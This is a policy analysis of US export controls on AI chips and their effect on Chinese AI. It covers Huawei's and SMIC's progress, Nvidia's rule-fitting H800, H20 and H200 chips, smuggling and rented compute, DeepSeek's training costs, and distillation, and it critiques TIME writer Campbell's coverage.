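On this measure the gap has held at about five years and may have grown slightly. It looks a little smaller when counted in nodes, because TSMC now takes longer to reach each new one. The real gap is probably wider once yield and output are considered. NPR's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own* (2025) reported that China had put more than $200 billion into its chip industry and could design and prototype relatively advanced chips, but had not mastered mass production.

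Campbell's 2021 verdict has therefore proved more accurate than the 2025 claim that the gap was closing. But he gave SMIC too little credit. It has roughly kept pace with TSMC for several years without the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that other leading chipmakers consider essential.

People disagree, even within Huawei, about how much of this progress China owes to the controls. *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, thanked the United States for enabling China's chip supply chain to grow. ITIF similarly argues that the controls made Huawei a stronger competitor, and cites the company's claim to have replaced more than 13,000 components by 2023. But ITIF also says that Huawei had been preparing for American restrictions since 2012, so some of this progress would have happened anyway.

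He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip division, said in Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) that the company's progress by the usual route of shrinking transistors plateaued six years ago, after the controls hit. Xu and He may both be right, because Huawei's Chinese suppliers gained a large customer when Huawei lost access to the best foundry in the world.

In May 2026, He announced a way around the problem. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits vertically, which shortens the distance that signals travel, and expects to match the performance of 1.4 nm chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (May 26)* (2026). Analysts at Bernstein called the plan another "DeepSeek moment", the Financial Times reported in *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*. But stacking uses more silicon for each chip, when Huawei is already short of good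 wafers, and it makes heat harder to remove. TSMC plans to start making 1.4 nm chips in 2028, so Huawei would be three years behind even if it meets its target.

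## Nvidia's sales to China and whether the controls slow Chinese AI

Huawei cannot yet make enough good AI chips for all of China, so Chinese AI companies still care a great deal about what Nvidia is allowed to sell them. Campbell has covered the subject in at least four pieces for TIME, all from 2025 and 2026. He writes less about the export controls than about how Chinese companies manage despite them. His colleagues wrote several of the magazine's articles on the controls, including Harry Booth's *How China Is Advancing in AI Despite U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2025).

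### Campbell on DeepSeek and Chinese AI

The earliest of the four is a short profile of Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, for TIME's 2025 list of influential people. In January 2025 DeepSeek had released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In *Liang Wenfeng*, Campbell (2025) stated as fact that R1 used "just a fraction" of the advanced Nvidia chips, and wrote that Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value as a result. Nine months later he wrote only that DeepSeek was "purporting" to use so few chips, and that others hotly contested the claim.

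That more careful wording comes from *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, Campbell's fullest treatment of the subject, which TIME published on 27 January 2026. Campbell argues that China has many engineers, low costs and generous state support, and that it is trying to spread AI through its economy while Washington talks of a race to human-level AI. Beijing wants AI in 90% of the economy by 2030. The start-up MiniMax aims to match OpenAI's services at about a tenth of the cost. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Alibaba's Qwen model as "fast and cheap".

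Campbell writes that until China closes its "hardware deficit", its ambitions depend on undercutting Western competitors with robots and other physical uses of AI. So he treats the chip shortage as real but doubts that it will decide the contest, and he never says outright whether the controls work.

The people Campbell quotes lean against the controls, and nobody in the article defends them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, calls it "lunacy" to think that China has no technology industry. Baidu's Robin Li would like Nvidia's best chips but is "not so worried" about the restrictions. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, comes closest to an opposing view when he says that the United States is "very well positioned" for a long contest over adoption.

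In the full interview, which TIME had published two days earlier, Campbell asked Li whether China had broken free of American chips. Li said no, and put China "two, three generations behind" in AI chips. The article used a milder phrase from the same answer, "a few years".

### How Nvidia fits a chip to the rules

Nvidia has designed two main AI chips around successive versions of the US rules, the H800 and the H20.

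Nvidia could avoid the October 2022 rule by getting a chip under either of the rule's two thresholds. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a processing score of roughly 15,800. Cutting that below the threshold of 4,800 would have ruined the chip. Instead, Nvidia reduced the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, well under the limit of 600, and sold the result as the H800.

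That stopped working when the October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, so Nvidia cut computing speed instead. The H20 performs only 148 trillion operations a second, for a score of 2,368, but it matches the H100's interconnect speed and has better memory. The new rule covered chips that scored 2,400 or more at even a modest performance density, and chips that scored 1,600 or more at a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it a density of 2.9, so it narrowly avoids both criteria.

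The H20's fast memory matters because a finished model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes a second, can do this at most 48 times a second, while an H20, which reads 4 terabytes a second, can do it up to 57 times. This is why Fortune (2025) could describe the H20 as faster than the H100 at running a model, though slower at training one. The advantage shrinks when a data centre answers many users at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them, and calculation speed becomes the limit. Still, models like R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which made the H20 more useful than it had seemed when Nvidia designed it.

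### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China without a licence. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge and that its rival AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion in revenue. Three months later the administration let H20 sales resume, according to Becher in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their Chinese revenue in return for licences, an arrangement that UnHerd (2025) called unprecedented for an American company.

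Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the thinking in July, saying America should sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Campbell and his two co-authors reported in the Person of the Year feature that this remark spurred China to ban Nvidia's chips altogether. The remark may have hastened the ban, but Beijing already had a good reason to want Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

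On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. Campbell's January article overstates the H200's rank by calling it Nvidia's "second-most powerful" chip. It was the best chip of the previous generation, as his colleague Billy Perrigo explained in TIME (2025), and several newer models were more powerful. Allowing its sale was still a large concession, since the H200 has almost seven times the H20's processing score.

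| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | free of the licence rule until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | stopped April 2025, allowed again July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | US opening announced December 2025 |

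Citing Reuters, Campbell reported that Beijing was blocking imports of the H200 by late January 2026. He presumed that it wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. In May the US government reportedly cleared sales to ten Chinese firms, according to BISI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* recounts that Huang joined Trump's delegation to Beijing that month at the last minute, but that the US trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. Huang also said that month that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei.

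### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Megaspeed

Chinese companies have two other ways to use Nvidia's best chips. The first is smuggling, which is illegal. A smuggler orders the chips through a company in a third country and ships them on to China. The second is renting time on chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, which was largely legal because the rules governed where chips went and barely covered remote use. In both cases a foreign company orders the chips for an apparently normal reason, so an American official reading the paperwork may struggle to tell smuggling from renting.

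Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have the processing power of about 935,000 H20s. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in another $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 ban.

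Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of diverting chips to China. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 after revelations of extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) suggested in early December that he might return.

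On 16 November, days after the resignation, the Commerce Department announced a rule on chips outside China. It restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, welcomed the step as overdue but described the government as "proposing" it, so it may not have taken effect at once. Lutnick, the official who wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology, has wide discretion under the rule over which buyers need extra safeguards, as Wang (2026) reported for TIME in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*.

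Other gaps may remain. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes one involving the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker.

### DeepSeek as evidence against the controls

The best-known argument that the controls have failed is based on V3, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024, a month before R1. The company reported training it for $5.6 million, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rates it at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use limited resources more efficiently.

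DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. According to DeepSeek's technical report, engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. They would have needed some of this work on H100s too, but the H800's slower connections made it more important.

The cost figure is much less impressive than it looks because it covers only the final training run. It assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour, and it leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Campbell's January article nevertheless compares V3's "$6 million" with the tens of billions that Meta has spent on AI, in a passage about the views of the Beijing professor Zhu Song-chun. That compares one training run with a company's whole investment. Gregory Allen of CSIS had already warned a House committee that such comparisons were not "apples-to-apples".

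DeepSeek also had good American chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Liang began buying thousands of them in 2021, before the controls. The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. V3 is therefore weak evidence of how a company would fare under rules that worked as intended. It is better evidence that the 2022 rule was badly drafted, which Washington had accepted by October 2023.

If scarcity helped, one would expect the companies with the fewest chips to lead the field, as RAND's commentary, first published in The Wire China, pointed out. American companies also look for efficiencies, and can apply them to many more chips. A shortage may make engineers more careful, but it also limits how many ideas they can try.

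### What the shortage costs Chinese companies

Comments by Liang, DeepSeek's founder, are strong evidence that the controls work. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Any founder would like more chips, but Liang was describing what held his company back, and he said it six months before DeepSeek's success convinced many people that the controls were useless.

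Export rules and supply shortages also slowed DeepSeek's work on R2, the planned successor to R1, according to an opinion article reposted by Citizen Power for China. The article adds that Beijing's pressure to use Huawei's chips made the delay worse.

Campbell also understates the gap between the chips. He writes that Huawei's Ascend 910C offers about 76% of the H200's processing power and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, but those numbers are theoretical maximums. On certain tasks, the 910C has reached at best about 60% of the performance of the H100, which has the same processor as the H200.

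Campbell also presents Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as a rival to Nvidia's NVL72, which uses newer chips than the H200. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the processing power, but it uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, so each Huawei chip contributes less than a third as much as each of Nvidia's. The system also draws almost four times the electricity, which is tolerable because China has plenty. The number of chips it needs is a bigger problem because SMIC's production capacity is limited.

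Huang disagrees. He told Fox Business, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". On a podcast covered by PC Gamer, he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that the policy had "largely backfired". He is right that Nvidia lost the market and that Huawei gained from it, but Beijing contributed by blocking chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. Nvidia's market share also does not measure how much computing its former Chinese customers have. Li is still asking for Nvidia's chips and smugglers still find buyers, which suggests that China does not have all the chips it needs.

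### Distillation and the gap in late 2026

Some recent Chinese progress may have come from American models as well as American chips. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. This avoids much of the computing that the stronger model's developer needed to learn how to produce good answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

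In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

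How much of China's AI progress comes from distillation affects how to judge the chip controls. If most of it does, Chinese companies are getting around the chip shortage in a way that depends on American companies continuing to move ahead, and Washington could limit this without changing the chip controls. If little of it does, Chinese developers are doing well by themselves on limited hardware. The size of the gap between Chinese and American AI can't settle the question, because companies that copy and companies that learn from published research would both tend to stay a short distance behind the leaders.

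In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. The phrase "caught up" in the headline of Campbell's January article is therefore too strong, though Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but by far less than one would expect from the gap in hardware.

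Campbell's emphasis on cost has held up well. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to The Record, the chairs' examples included Airbnb, which Campbell had used to make the same point ten months earlier.
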